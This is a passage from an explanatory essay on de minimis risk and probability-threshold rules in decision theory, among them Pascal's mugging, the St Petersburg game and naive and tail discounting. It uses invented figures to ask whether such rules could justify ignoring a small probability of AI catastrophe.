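# Ignoring tiny-probability AI catastrophes: threshold rules under model uncertainty

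## Expected value, tiny probabilities and the idea of ignoring small risks

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Its standard method weights every possible outcome by its probability. A threshold rule instead permits or requires a person to ignore outcomes beyond a set cutoff, usually because they are so improbable. People follow rough versions of such rules all the time. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, the philosopher Martin Smith imagines driving to the local shops for a missing ingredient without considering the risk of a fatal crash. He treats the crash as a de minimis risk, one so small that a person may legitimately ignore it when making a decision.

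Catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence are a harder case than the drive to the shops. The possible loss is among the largest imaginable, and people disagree about whether it could happen at all and how probable it is. Whether a threshold rule could justify ignoring these risks depends on what the rule measures and where the probabilities come from.

### Expected value

The expected value of an option is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For an option A with possible outcomes O:

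EV(A) = sum over all O of [probability of O, given A] × [value of O]

The article *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares two hypothetical charities. Charity A saves one person for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. The expected number of lives saved is 1 for A and 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10 for B, so a person who maximizes expected value gives to B, knowing that the money will most likely save nobody.

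As Smith points out, this formula includes every outcome with a probability above zero, and an outcome with an extreme enough value can determine the result. Some philosophers think this is right. They see ignoring small risks as a useful shortcut for people with limited time and attention, but think an ideal reasoner would count every outcome.

### When a tiny probability takes over

Smith's main example is meant to put pressure on that view. A stranger demands his wallet. When Smith refuses, the stranger claims to have the authority to order a nuclear strike and threatens to use it, at a cost of billions of lives. Smith doesn't believe him for a moment, but can't rule the claim out completely. Suppose the probability that the stranger is telling the truth is one in a billion, and that the strike would kill five billion people. Keeping the wallet then carries an expected cost of

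0.000000001 × 5,000,000,000 = 5 deaths.

Five deaths are far worse than a lost wallet, so a person who maximizes expected value has to hand it over.

A natural objection is that the probability is closer to one in a hundred billion than one in a billion. Smith answers that the stakes can also be raised, because the calculation so far counts only human deaths. Including animals, the suffering of survivors and all the people who would never be born might make the war trillions of times worse than losing a wallet. Smith thinks it is rational to keep the wallet however bad the threatened war would be. He says expected utility theory has several possible replies, and he regards the case as a reason to develop alternatives and see what they offer rather than as a refutation of the theory.

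Such cases are called Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term in an online post in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it to the academic literature in 2009, with a mugger who makes promises instead of threats. The name alludes to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God, but the mugging works with finite rewards. *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, an essay from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes a mugger who offers $1 billion tomorrow for a wallet that holds $1 today. To maximise expected value, anyone who puts the probability of payment above one in a billion should accept. One response is that bigger promises deserve less belief. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promised sum grows, the mugger gains nothing by raising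 the offer.

The mugging raises a more general view that philosophers call fanaticism, which holds that a tiny probability of a large enough payoff is better than a modest good that is certain. For losses, a fanatic would accept a sure harm to avoid a tiny probability of a sufficiently enormous one. Rethink Priorities sets out a serious argument for this view. Saving one life for certain is good. Saving 10 billion lives with probability 0.999999 seems far better, and saving 10 billion times 10 billion lives with probability 0.999998 seems better again. Each step slightly lowers the probability and vastly increases the number of lives at stake. After enough steps the probability is tiny, but if every gamble is better than the one before it, the last must be better than saving one life for certain. An opponent has to reject a particular step or deny that "better than" is transitive.

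*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that avoiding fanaticism also creates severe problems, such as making the ranking of options depend on remote events they don't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney, 2026) argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the strongest forms of fanaticism and of its opposite.

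### The St Petersburg game and the first threshold rule

The proposal to ignore very small probabilities is about three centuries old, and it began with a game. In the modern version, a fair coin is flipped until it first lands heads, and the player wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on, doubling each time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* gives the calculation:

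½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum is infinite. A person who maximizes expected money should therefore pay any finite price to play once, even though there is a 75% chance that the prize will be $4 or less.

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the puzzle, with a die in place of the coin, in a letter to Pierre Rémond de Montmort in September 1713. Their letters are available in English in Bernoulli and Montmort's *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). Montmort replied that the problem was easy because it only required summing a series, but he did not work out the sum. In February 1714 Bernoulli pointed out that the expectation is infinite, yet a player who paid such a price would certainly lose. He concluded that the fair value of a gamble is not always its average, because cases of very small probability "must be neglected and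 counted for nulls", however much they might pay. He thought the same held for large lotteries with one or two huge prizes, where a ticket is worth less than its proportional share of the pot. Montmort could not believe that the player's advantage was infinite, but he was also unwilling to give up the averaging rule.

In 1728, the Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer introduced the simpler coin version of the game, with prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on, and offered a different explanation of the puzzle, based on the value of the prizes. He argued that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it, and that past a certain fortune more coins add little. If no prize is worth more than 2²⁴ coins, about 17 million, the game is worth 13 coins. If the value of money grows with the square root of the amount, the fair price drops below 3. This idea, now called diminishing marginal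 utility, became a standard part of decision theory. But it doesn't solve the puzzle, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the prizes can be raised enough to make up for the diminishing value of money, and the sum is then infinite again.

Cramer did not persuade Bernoulli. Bernoulli replied that people refuse to pay 20 coins because they regard the loss as certain, whether or not 100 million coins would please them more than 10 million. But he saw a weakness in his own proposal, because he could not find where the cutoff belonged. It would be odd to count a probability of 1/100 as nothing while taking 1/99 seriously.

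His attempt to work around this shows how much it matters where the threshold is set. Suppose a sensible person treats winning more than 20 coins as impossible. In Cramer's game the next prize up is 32 coins, and the probability of winning 32 or more is 1/32. If the person ignores every probability of 1/32 or less, they also ignore the 16-coin prize, which has a probability of exactly 1/32, and the game is worth 2 coins. If they ignore only probabilities below 1/32, they count the 16-coin prize and the game is worth 2½ coins.

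In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000 as the level below which a probability can be ignored. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 gives no thought to dying within the next day, and the mortality tables of the time put the odds against it at 10,189 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Buffon infers what people ought to ignore from what they do ignore, which requires the further premise that everyday reactions to risk are rational.

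Bradley Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, revived the proposal and named it Nicolausian discounting after its inventor. The rule sets very small probabilities to zero, whatever is at stake, and then maximizes expected utility over what remains. One of his reasons is that people live only once. Someone who takes a long-shot gamble a single time will almost certainly lose, so its high average return is little comfort. Monton derives his own cutoff from the St Petersburg game. He would pay $50 to play, and since each flip adds $1 to the expected value, that amounts to counting the first 50 flips and ignoring the rest. Rethink Priorities calculates that his cutoff lies between 1/2⁵⁰ and 1/2⁵¹, on the order of one in a quadrillion, which is about a hundred billion times lower than Buffon's.

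### Chance, credence and models

The small probabilities in these puzzles are of two kinds. In the St Petersburg game, everyone knows how the coin works, and the probability that the first heads comes on the hundredth flip is exactly 1/2¹⁰⁰. The probability that the mugger is honest is a degree of belief. A person might put it at one in a billion because they strongly doubt him, but nobody knows how often muggers keep such promises.

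This section uses four terms to keep the two kinds apart. A *model* is a general account of how the world works, including what can happen and how likely it is. *Chance* is the probability a model gives to an outcome. *Credence* is a person's degree of confidence, from 0 to 1, that an outcome will happen or that a model is true. A *possible world* is one way things could be, specified in every detail, so many possible worlds can fit a single model. Kaczmarek's example, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, is a world just like this one except that he has crossed his left leg over his right instead of the other way around.

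Roulette shows how the terms work together. An American wheel has 38 pockets, 18 of them red, so at a well-regulated casino the chance of red is 18/38, or about 0.47. Rethink Priorities then moves the game to an unfamiliar, unregulated casino, where the player has credence 0.5 that the wheel is fair and 0.5 that someone has rigged it to land on black every time. On the second model the chance of red is zero, and no possible world that fits the model has the ball landing on red. The player's overall credence in red is

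0.5 × 0.4737 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.2368.

This is an averaged probability, calculated by multiplying the outcome's probability in each model by the credence in that model and adding the results. The 0.2368 figure reflects the player's uncertainty about which wheel is on the table, and is not the chance of red on either wheel.

A very small averaged probability can therefore come from a small chance under a model someone is sure of, or from a very low credence in a model that guarantees the outcome. If a roulette wheel is known to be fair, the chance of the number 12 coming up four times running is about one in two million. Someone might instead have a credence of one in two million that a wheel is rigged to land on 12 every time, which would make four 12s in a row certain.

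### Two models of AI and two ways to dismiss a catastrophe

According to a Rethink Priorities essay, most realistic long shots involve uncertainty about models. One of its examples is giving money to avert an AI apocalypse. The essay claims that any probability a person assigns to such an apocalypse will reflect their credences over different accounts of how the world works, but it does not claim that the apocalypse is extremely improbable.

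Two such accounts are enough to show the structure. In the *growth model*, AI comes to exceed human ability across a broad range of tasks. In the *plateau model*, AI capability levels off before that point. Both are simplifications, and a real forecaster would have many models in between. An *AI catastrophe* is an outcome in which AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, even if nobody dies from that loss. The term excludes mass unemployment and a series of damaging accidents, however serious.

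The chance of catastrophe may differ greatly between the two models, but the plateau model need not put it at zero, since an AI system well short of broad superiority might still help someone cause mass death. Take some invented figures: credence 0.2 in the growth model, where the chance of catastrophe is 0.05, and credence 0.8 in the plateau model, where it is 0.001. The averaged probability is

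0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0108,

or slightly over 1%, and nearly all of it comes from the model that the person thinks is probably false.

One could argue for ignoring such a catastrophe because it is too improbable. This argument, made by writers from Bernoulli to Monton, requires a cutoff and a probability for the catastrophe that falls below it.

The other argument is that the catastrophe is too far-fetched. Kaczmarek uses two cases to show how this differs from being improbable. In the first, a shifty man asks for Kaczmarek's pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the second, a warlord asks for the same change and promises to release medicine he is withholding from millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have equal expected value. He would refuse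 the first and accept the second, and he suspects most people would too. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely but fits everything people know about weather, whereas a spell that works across dimensions would overturn their understanding of the world. Smith also looks for a standard other than probability, based on how abnormal an outcome would be given the evidence. To dismiss an AI catastrophe on grounds like these, a person would have to show that it is far-fetched in the way the spell is, and not just unlikely like the snow.

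## Ignoring outcomes below a probability threshold

The most direct way to turn Bernoulli's proposal into a decision rule is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below a cutoff. The simplest version of this rule has a clear formula but a serious fault, and the versions that fix the fault make catastrophes harder to dismiss.

### The rule and its formula

Smith sets a threshold t, a number slightly above zero. A person then evaluates an option A as follows:

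1. List the possible outcomes of A and cross out every outcome whose probability, given A, is below t.
2. Rescale the probabilities of the remaining outcomes so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Multiply the value of each remaining outcome by its rescaled probability, and add up the results.

Smith calls the total the de minimis expected utility of A:

DEU(A) = sum over all O of [probability of O, given A and given that no outcome below t occurs] × [value of O]

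The only change from the expected value formula is the extra condition inside the first bracket. Kosonen (2022) calls this rule naive discounting in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*.

An invented example shows how much the condition can matter. A company is deciding whether to release an AI system. Release has a 0.75 probability of a large benefit worth 10, a 0.24995 probability of a modest benefit worth 2, and a 0.00005 probability of human extinction, which the company values at −1,000,000. Keeping the system back is worth 0. The expected value of release is

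0.75 × 10 + 0.24995 × 2 − 0.00005 × 1,000,000 ≈ −42.

With t at 1 in 10,000, extinction drops out, and the other two probabilities each grow slightly when divided by 0.99995:

(0.75 × 10 + 0.24995 × 2) ÷ 0.99995 ≈ 8.

An expected value maximizer withholds the system, and a naive discounter releases it. The discounter's figure would still be 8 even if extinction were a trillion times worse.

Smith also applies the rule to ordinary ethics. Many people think that no number of mild headaches could be as bad as one death. If every headache counts the same, expected utility theory can represent this view only by making a death infinitely bad, and an infinite loss stays infinite however small its probability. Someone with those values could never drive to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, because the drive carries some risk of a fatal crash. The threshold rule allows the trip if that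 risk is below t.

Smith interprets the rule as permitting people to ignore de minimis risks, while Monton interprets it as requiring them to. On Smith's reading, a person who ignores an improbable AI catastrophe has no grounds to call someone who prepares for it irrational. Smith doesn't think the rule works as it stands, partly because it would let people ignore a death in a lottery with enough tickets, and partly because of the problem of dividing outcomes described below.

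### Where the threshold goes

Besides Buffon and Monton, the French mathematician Condorcet proposed a definite number.

| Writer | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | The daily risk of death that a healthy man of 56 ignores |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | A man of 47 is this much more likely than a man of 37 to die within a day, and nobody loses sleep over the difference |
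| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | The price he would pay for the St Petersburg game |

Kosonen uses thresholds of 0.02 and 0.03 to keep her arithmetic simple, but she calls 0.03 implausible and doesn't propose a threshold herself. Monton thinks each person may set their own threshold, within reason. Kosonen finds that acceptable for private choices but less so in ethics, where the question is which prospect is better. An AI catastrophe would affect everyone, and a personal threshold is a weak justification for ignoring a risk that could kill other people.

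Regulators have a similar debate about where to set the threshold. According to Smith, some advocates of de minimis risk management want one fixed number for every context, which critics call arbitrary. Other advocates tie the threshold to background risk. To judge a new food additive, for instance, they would compare the risk of the worst harm it might do with the risk of similar harm that people already face. Critics reply that background risk varies by time and place, and that people don't always ignore it.

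Smith answers the charge of arbitrariness by arguing that a decision theory doesn't have to supply the threshold. The threshold can be an input, like a person's values, and judgments about particular cases can help to set it. For example, someone who is sure that it is rational to refuse the mugger must set t above the probability that the mugger is honest. This is a fair defence, but it limits the theory's use in disputes about AI. A threshold gives independent support to the judgment that an AI catastrophe is ignorable only if it was set using other cases, rather than that judgment itself.

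Even a well-chosen threshold treats nearly equal probabilities differently, the kind of problem that troubled Bernoulli. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses a threshold of 0.00001 as an example. If there is no limit to how valuable a payoff can be, then for any certain good, a 0.000011 probability of some enormous payoff is still better. That gamble seems hardly better than one with a probability of 0.00001, so no threshold excludes all the objectionable gambles and only those. A vague threshold might reduce the problem, since it is also vague which gambles are objectionable. For AI risk, however, a vague threshold would leave a range of probabilities where nobody could say whether the rule applied.

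### Dividing an outcome until it disappears

The more serious fault is that the result depends on how outcomes are grouped. In Smith's example, a man wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 similar houses has asbestos in the walls. Half of those houses have blue asbestos and half have brown, which is equally harmful. He ignores outcomes with a probability below 1 in 15,000. If he lists "blue asbestos dust" and "brown asbestos dust" separately, each has a probability of 1 in 20,000, so he ignores both and drills. If he lists "asbestos dust" as one outcome, its probability is 1 in 10,000 and he has to take it into account. The danger is the same in both cases, and a person who maximizes expected value gets the same answer from either list.

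The same thing happens when someone divides an AI catastrophe by date. The invented figures given earlier for the growth and plateau models produced an averaged probability of 0.0108. Suppose this is the probability of a catastrophe within the next hundred years, and that the danger is the same at every moment.

| How the catastrophe is divided | Probability of each piece | Below Buffon's threshold? | Below Condorcet's? | Below Monton's? |
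|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.0108 | No | No | No |
| By year | 0.000108 | No | No | No |
| By month | 0.000009 | Yes | No | No |
| By week | 0.000002 | Yes | Yes | No |
| By second, and by which of 10,000 data centres it starts in | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even a risk of over 1% is ignored at every proposed threshold if it is divided into a long enough list of outcomes. Dividing by cause has the same effect, for example by listing a separate outcome for each pathogen that an AI system might help a terrorist to make. In Kosonen's example, which divides by victim, people at a celebration fire guns into the air. The probability that a falling bullet hits any particular person is negligible, but a bullet will very probably hit someone.

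In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen says it would be mad to ignore a high total risk because the risk in each hour is tiny, but that it is hard to see how naive discounting avoids this. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) think a threshold has no place in a theory of how people ought to decide. They argue that it either leads people to ignore risks they shouldn't, such as the sure death of a person, or is unusable by ordinary people with limited information.

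Defenders of the rule have several ways to choose a list. One is to prefer the most detailed list, since it contains the most information, but Smith shows that the rule then fails. Drilling also releases plaster, wood and concrete, and someone who recorded the exact quantities could distinguish millions of outcomes, all below the threshold. Step 1 would then cross out every outcome, leaving nothing to rescale in step 2. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a similar case, a game that pays a randomly chosen whole number of dollars between −1 and some huge number. Anyone should want to play, but the rule would ignore every possible outcome because each one is too improbable.

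A relative threshold avoids the collapse because a person ignores an outcome only if it is much less probable than some other outcome on the list, so at least one always remains. But if the list consists of millions of equally improbable outcomes, none is much less probable than another, and the person ignores nothing.

A forum post, *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, suggests merging neighbouring outcomes before applying the threshold. This handles Pruss's game well, and it would recombine the AI catastrophe outcomes that were split by week. But it doesn't settle how far the merging should go. If a catastrophe this week should be merged with one next week, a catastrophe caused by AI might also need to be merged with one caused by nuclear war, and a small enough AI risk would then count only because it was merged with other risks.

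Kosonen suggests treating two outcomes as the same when a person has no preference between them. Blue and brown asbestos then correctly count as one outcome. But human extinction on 15 February and on 16 February differ by a day of life for everyone on Earth, so the catastrophe is still divided into separate outcomes by day. Kosonen calls it absurd to divide outcomes this way and then discount them, because the total risk of extinction could be arbitrarily high. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues more broadly that people who ignore even extremely remote possibilities seriously impair their ability to choose rationally, partly because their choices unavoidably depend on how they divide the possibilities.

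Whether naive discounting lets us ignore AI catastrophe therefore depends on how we list the possible outcomes. Someone who uses it to dismiss the risk has to explain why their list is the right one. The usual explanation is that the total probability of catastrophe is what matters, but that rules out the finer lists that make the risk easy to dismiss.

### From naive discounting to tail discounting

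Naive discounting has another fault, which led Kosonen to look for alternatives. A naive discounter is indifferent between a free lottery ticket with a below-threshold chance of paying $1,000,000 and a ticket that never pays anything, even though the first can't turn out worse and might turn out better. Decision theorists say that the first ticket dominates the second, and the principle that a person should prefer the dominant option is among the most widely accepted.

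The obvious fix is to use improbable outcomes as a tiebreaker. Kosonen calls this lexical discounting and shows that it fails in a slightly more complicated case. Each column is a possible state of the world, shown with its probability, and the threshold is 0.03.

| | State 1 (0.49) | State 2 (0.01) | State 3 (0.01) | State 4 (0.49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Lottery B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

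B dominates A, because it pays $90 more in state 2 and the same in every other state. The $100 prize is too improbable to count in either lottery. After dropping it, a lexical discounter values A at 0.5 ÷ 0.99 × 10 ≈ $5.05 and B at 0.49 ÷ 0.98 × 10 = $5. Since these values differ, the $100 prize isn't needed as a tiebreaker, and the discounter prefers A. B's extra chance of $100 lowers its value because it replaces a chance of $10 that would have counted.

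Kosonen next considers state discounting, in which a person ignores improbable states instead of improbable outcomes. Ignoring states 2 and 3 makes the lotteries tie, and the tiebreaker correctly favours B. But state discounting can make preferences cyclical. Suppose a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the threshold is now 0.02. Option X pays $1,000 on a 1 or a 2. Option Y always pays $10. Option Z pays $1,000 on a 1 and $1 otherwise.

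- X beats Y. The numbers 1 and 2 together have a probability of 0.02, which is just enough to count, and X is worth $20 on average.
- Y beats Z. Z's big prize has a probability of only 0.01, so the comparison is between $10 and $1.
- Z beats X. The options pay the same on a 1 and different amounts on a 2, which makes these two separate states of 0.01 each. With both gone, Z pays $1 and X pays nothing.

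Comparing all three options at once removes the cycle, but then adding Z reverses the choice between X and Y. If we instead compare each option only with doing nothing, we repeat the mistake about lotteries A and B.

Tail discounting, as defined by Beckstead and Thomas, does better. It ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best. An outcome is in the bottom tail if the probability of getting it or something worse is below the threshold, and in the top tail if the same is true of getting it or something better. Outcomes between the tails are normal. A person compares options by their expected value given that a normal outcome occurs, and considers the tails only to break ties. If an outcome straddles the edge of a tail, the person leaves out only the part of its probability inside the tail.

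With a threshold of 0.03, a tail discounter values lotteries A and B like this:

- In lottery A, the bottom 0.03 comes off the probability of winning nothing, which falls from 0.49 to 0.46. The top 0.03 consists of the 0.01 probability of $100 and 0.02 of the probability of $10, which falls from 0.50 to 0.48.
- In lottery B, the probability of nothing also falls to 0.46. The top 0.03 consists of the 0.02 probability of $100 and 0.01 of the probability of $10, which falls from 0.49 to 0.48.

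In each lottery, the remaining outcomes have a total probability of 0.94 and an expected value of 0.48 ÷ 0.94 × 10 ≈ $5.11. The lotteries tie exactly, so the person compares their full expected values, $6 for A and $6.90 for B, and picks B.

Tail discounting also deals with the division problem, because splitting an outcome doesn't change the ranking or the total probability of getting something at least as bad. The man with the drill faces a 1 in 10,000 probability of asbestos dust however he lists the colours. At his threshold of 1 in 15,000, he ignores two thirds of that probability and counts the remaining 1 in 30,000.

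Pruss's rule is closely related to this one. It splits the probability threshold between the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, and it caps extreme values instead of deleting them, so an outcome beyond the cutoff counts as exactly as good or bad as the cutoff. Kosonen's stochastic discounting also caps extremes, but it treats gains and losses separately.

### Why tail discounting does not ignore extinction

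Kosonen argues that a tail discounter would have to count extinction by AI even if its probability were tiny. She thinks that some possible futures are worse than extinction and some are better, and that neither kind is very improbable. Extinction therefore falls among the normal outcomes rather than at the bottom of the ranking.

In the example of the company with the AI system, extinction was the worst outcome listed, with a probability of 0.00005. At a threshold of 0.0001, it lies wholly in the bottom tail, and tail discounting leads to the same choice as naive discounting. If the list also included a future worse than extinction, with a probability of 0.001 taken from that of a modest benefit, the probability of extinction or something worse would be 0.00105, about ten times the threshold. Tail discounting would then remove a tenth of the worse future's probability and leave extinction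 untouched. If the worse future had a probability of only 0.00001, the combined probability would be 0.00006 and both outcomes would be ignored.

Kosonen's argument depends on the premise that a future better than extinction and a future worse than extinction both have probabilities above the threshold. Few people would deny that a better future has a sizeable probability. To support the claim about a worse one, she points to the suffering of people and animals. The world may already contain more bad than good, and this may continue. To reject her claim at Buffon's threshold, a person would have to be more than 99.99% confident that the future will not be worse than extinction, and Monton's threshold would require far more confidence. Even 99.99% is a lot, given how much people disagree about the moral weight of animals and about what future technology will do to them.

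The premise is weaker for people who rank outcomes differently. Someone who counts only human deaths, or who thinks that any future with people in it is better than none, would rank no outcome below extinction. A tail discounter with either view could ignore extinction if its probability were low enough. Kosonen's conclusion therefore depends on a view about value as well as on probabilities, though many people hold that view.

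Tail discounting may count some AI catastrophes and ignore others. Most people would rank mass death followed by rebuilding as less bad than extinction, so if extinction counts, this does too. A permanent loss of human control could rank almost anywhere. If it led to enormous suffering, it would be among the worst outcomes, which tail discounting ignores first. The odd result is that someone might have to prepare for extinction while ignoring a less probable outcome that is even worse.

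Extinction also comes to count for a strange reason. Adding a worse future to the list moves extinction out of the tail, even though the company's system is no more likely to kill everyone. Kosonen notes that Pascal's mugging has the same feature. A person who already gives a sizeable probability to an afterlife as good as the mugger's prize can't treat that prize as extreme, and may have to pay him.

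Kosonen considers the objection that all this counts against tail discounting, because a rule that still counts an improbable extinction defeats the purpose of ignoring small probabilities. A critic could switch to a version that ranks the differences an option makes compared with doing nothing. Preventing extinction would be a huge and improbable difference, so it would fall in the tail and be ignored. That version concerns the effect of one action, not the probability of the catastrophe, and Kosonen argues that it fails for other reasons. Her simpler reply to people who dismiss these risks is that published estimates are well above any reasonable threshold, but the argument from tail discounting does not depend on those estimates being right.

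### Dominated choices and the price of a safeguard

Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson use the following table, which Smith reproduces in his reply to them, to make the dominance objection against threshold rules in general.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Action 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Action 1 is never worse than action 2 and is better in state 3. If state 3 is ignored as a de minimis risk, the two actions rank equally and a person may choose either. For example, action 1 could be running a free safety check on an AI system, action 2 skipping the check, and state 3 the system being dangerous.

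Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* offers two replies. The first accepts the result, since if it is legitimate to ignore state 3, it is also legitimate to treat the actions as equivalent. The second breaks ties by ordinary expected value, which selects action 1. Smith says this guarantees that nobody following the rule picks a dominated action. Kosonen's lotteries are not a counterexample, because the discounter in that case ignores state 2 for one lottery but not for the other. Smith's version fixes in advance which states to ignore and applies the same list to every action. It still needs a principled way to choose those states.

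The tie-break only helps when the precaution has no downside. Suppose the safety check lowers the payoff by a thousandth of a unit, so that action 1 yields 0.999 in every state. There is no longer a tie, and a person who ignores state 3 skips the check, even if the −1 becomes −1,000,000. Beckstead and Thomas point out more generally that breaking ties by dominance still gives implausible results when one option almost dominates another. Nearly every real safeguard has some downside, so the tie-break does little to protect against an AI catastrophe whose probability falls below the threshold.

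### Money pumps

Tail discounting avoids the problem in the dominance cases, but Kosonen shows that it is vulnerable to a money pump. This is a series of trades that each look attractive at the time but leave a person worse off than if they had refused them all. This happens because mixing gambles lowers the probability of each result, so a danger can fall below the threshold inside a mixture and rise above it later.

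We can build a money pump from one of her examples. A person holds either a safe ticket or a risky one, and both pay $1 with probability 0.98. With the remaining probability of 0.02, the safe ticket pays nothing, while the risky ticket gives an equal chance of winning $1 or losing $1,000,000. The threshold is 0.015.

At the start, the million-dollar loss has a probability of 0.01, which is below the threshold, so the tail discounter treats the risky ticket as a certain $1. The safe ticket has a 0.02 probability of paying nothing, which is above the threshold, so they pay a small fee to swap it for the risky one. If the 0.02 event happens, the probability of the loss rises to one half. They can't ignore that, so they pay again to swap the gamble for $0. Whether or not the event happens, they end up with what the safe ticket would have paid, minus the fees.

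An AI catastrophe that requires several unlikely steps has the same structure. Its probability may be below the threshold at first and above it once the first step has happened, and by then precautions may cost far more. Someone who knows their rule works this way can foresee paying more for precautions later.

One possible reply is resolute choice, which means making a plan at the start and sticking to it. A resolute holder of the risky ticket pays only one fee, but they have to go through with the coin toss even though it now looks disastrous. Pruss proposes applying the threshold to whole policies instead of single decisions, mainly to deal with small probabilities that build up over a long life. If a policy means taking the same small risk often enough, its total risk is no longer negligible. This improves how the threshold handles repeated risks, such as developing ever more powerful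 AI systems that each carry a small risk of catastrophe. It helps less with a one-off series of trades like the tickets, and Kosonen says the related proposal to judge similar choices together cannot be used against this kind of pump. She concludes that the problems of discounting undermine it as a theory of rational choice.

### Timidity and recklessness

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every way of valuing uncertain prospects has an unpleasant consequence. Their example is a series of trades like the steps in the argument for fanaticism. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person has a less than one in 10²¹ chance of getting 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and dies that night.

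There are three ways to respond. We can accept the whole series, as a fanatic would, which makes our theory *reckless*. We can reject at least one trade, which makes our theory *timid* and means that a tiny drop in probability can outweigh any increase in the prize. Or we can deny that "better than" is transitive.

Threshold rules are extremely timid. Under tail discounting, creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one with a probability just above it. The rule is worse when applied to harms. A tail discounter choosing between two AI systems would have to prefer one whose probability of causing extinction is just below the threshold to one whose probability of causing a minor inconvenience is just above it, if neither system carried any other risk. Beckstead and Thomas don't consider this view tenable.

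They don't endorse recklessness either. A reckless person must either accept that some gamble like the St Petersburg game is better than every one of its possible prizes, or give up the principle that an option at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. Given weak further assumptions, they must also prefer any probability of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good. So the objections to thresholds don't prove that every tiny probability deserves its full weight. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* goes further and argues that some of the standard arguments apply only to the less plausible moderate views, while the rest are also problems for fanatics.

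### Tarsney's impossibility result

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, shows that a rule limiting the influence of small probabilities in all cases would have serious drawbacks. He starts from the observation that small probabilities usually matter as small *changes* in a probability that isn't small. For example, humanity may well survive or go extinct whether or not someone works on reducing extinction risk, and the work shifts the odds slightly.

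A view that resists tiny probabilities in general would have to cover these cases. Tarsney calls it general anti-fanaticism. It says that for some improvement and some small probability p, a person should always prefer the improvement for certain to shifting a probability of p or less from a bad outcome to a good one, however far apart the two outcomes are. He proves that this conflicts with three modest principles:

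- For every outcome there is a better one.
- Getting a better outcome for certain is preferable to getting a worse outcome for certain.
- Preferences don't run in a circle.

An example with three equally probable states illustrates the proof. Each number in the table is how many times someone has applied the improvement to the same starting point.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
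| Option 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Option 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Option 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Option 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each move down the table adds one improvement in every state and takes four away in a single state. If a probability of one third counted as small, a general anti-fanatic would approve of every move, because each one accepts a small probability of a great loss in return for a sure gain. But together the moves lead from a certain 4 to a certain 3. The anti-fanatic must therefore prefer option 3 to option 0 when going step by step, but option 0 to option 3 when comparing them directly, so these preferences are circular. A realistic p requires more columns, and if p is one in a quadrillion, a quadrillion states are enough. Tarsney connects the proof to an older worry that people who consistently ignore small probabilities of catastrophe may make a catastrophe nearly inevitable in the long run.

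Tail discounting obeys all three principles, so it can't be generally anti-fanatical. It trims only the ends of the ranking, and a probability in the middle keeps its full weight. If the probability of near-term extinction is 0.5, a tail discounter will sacrifice as much as an expected value maximizer to lower it by a tiny amount. The rule therefore doesn't help someone who assigns a middling probability to an AI catastrophe and wants to avoid large sacrifices for tiny reductions in that probability.

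Tarsney constructs a rule, quantile discounting, that does meet the general condition. It compares two options percentile by percentile, from their worst results to their best, and ignores any advantage confined to a narrow band of percentiles, wherever that band lies. The rule produces circular preferences, as the proof implies it must. But if the threshold is small enough, the shortest cycle might take a quadrillion steps, so people are unlikely to complete one in practice.

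He prefers to give up the idea that a person must always have a preference. Someone might have no preference between the sure improvement and the small shift in probability, and might be free to choose either until their earlier choices committed them. They could then pass up tiny reductions in the risk of extinction for a very long time without contradicting themselves. But they could not claim that rationality required this, or that someone who took the reductions was making a mistake.

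## Ignoring outcomes too far from how the world seems to work

A probability threshold treats a lottery result and a working magic spell alike if they are equally probable. Some philosophers think such a rule fails to capture why people dismiss certain possibilities. On their view, a person may ignore an outcome because the world would have to be very different for it to happen, which is not true of every improbable outcome.

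### Easy possibilities and remote ones

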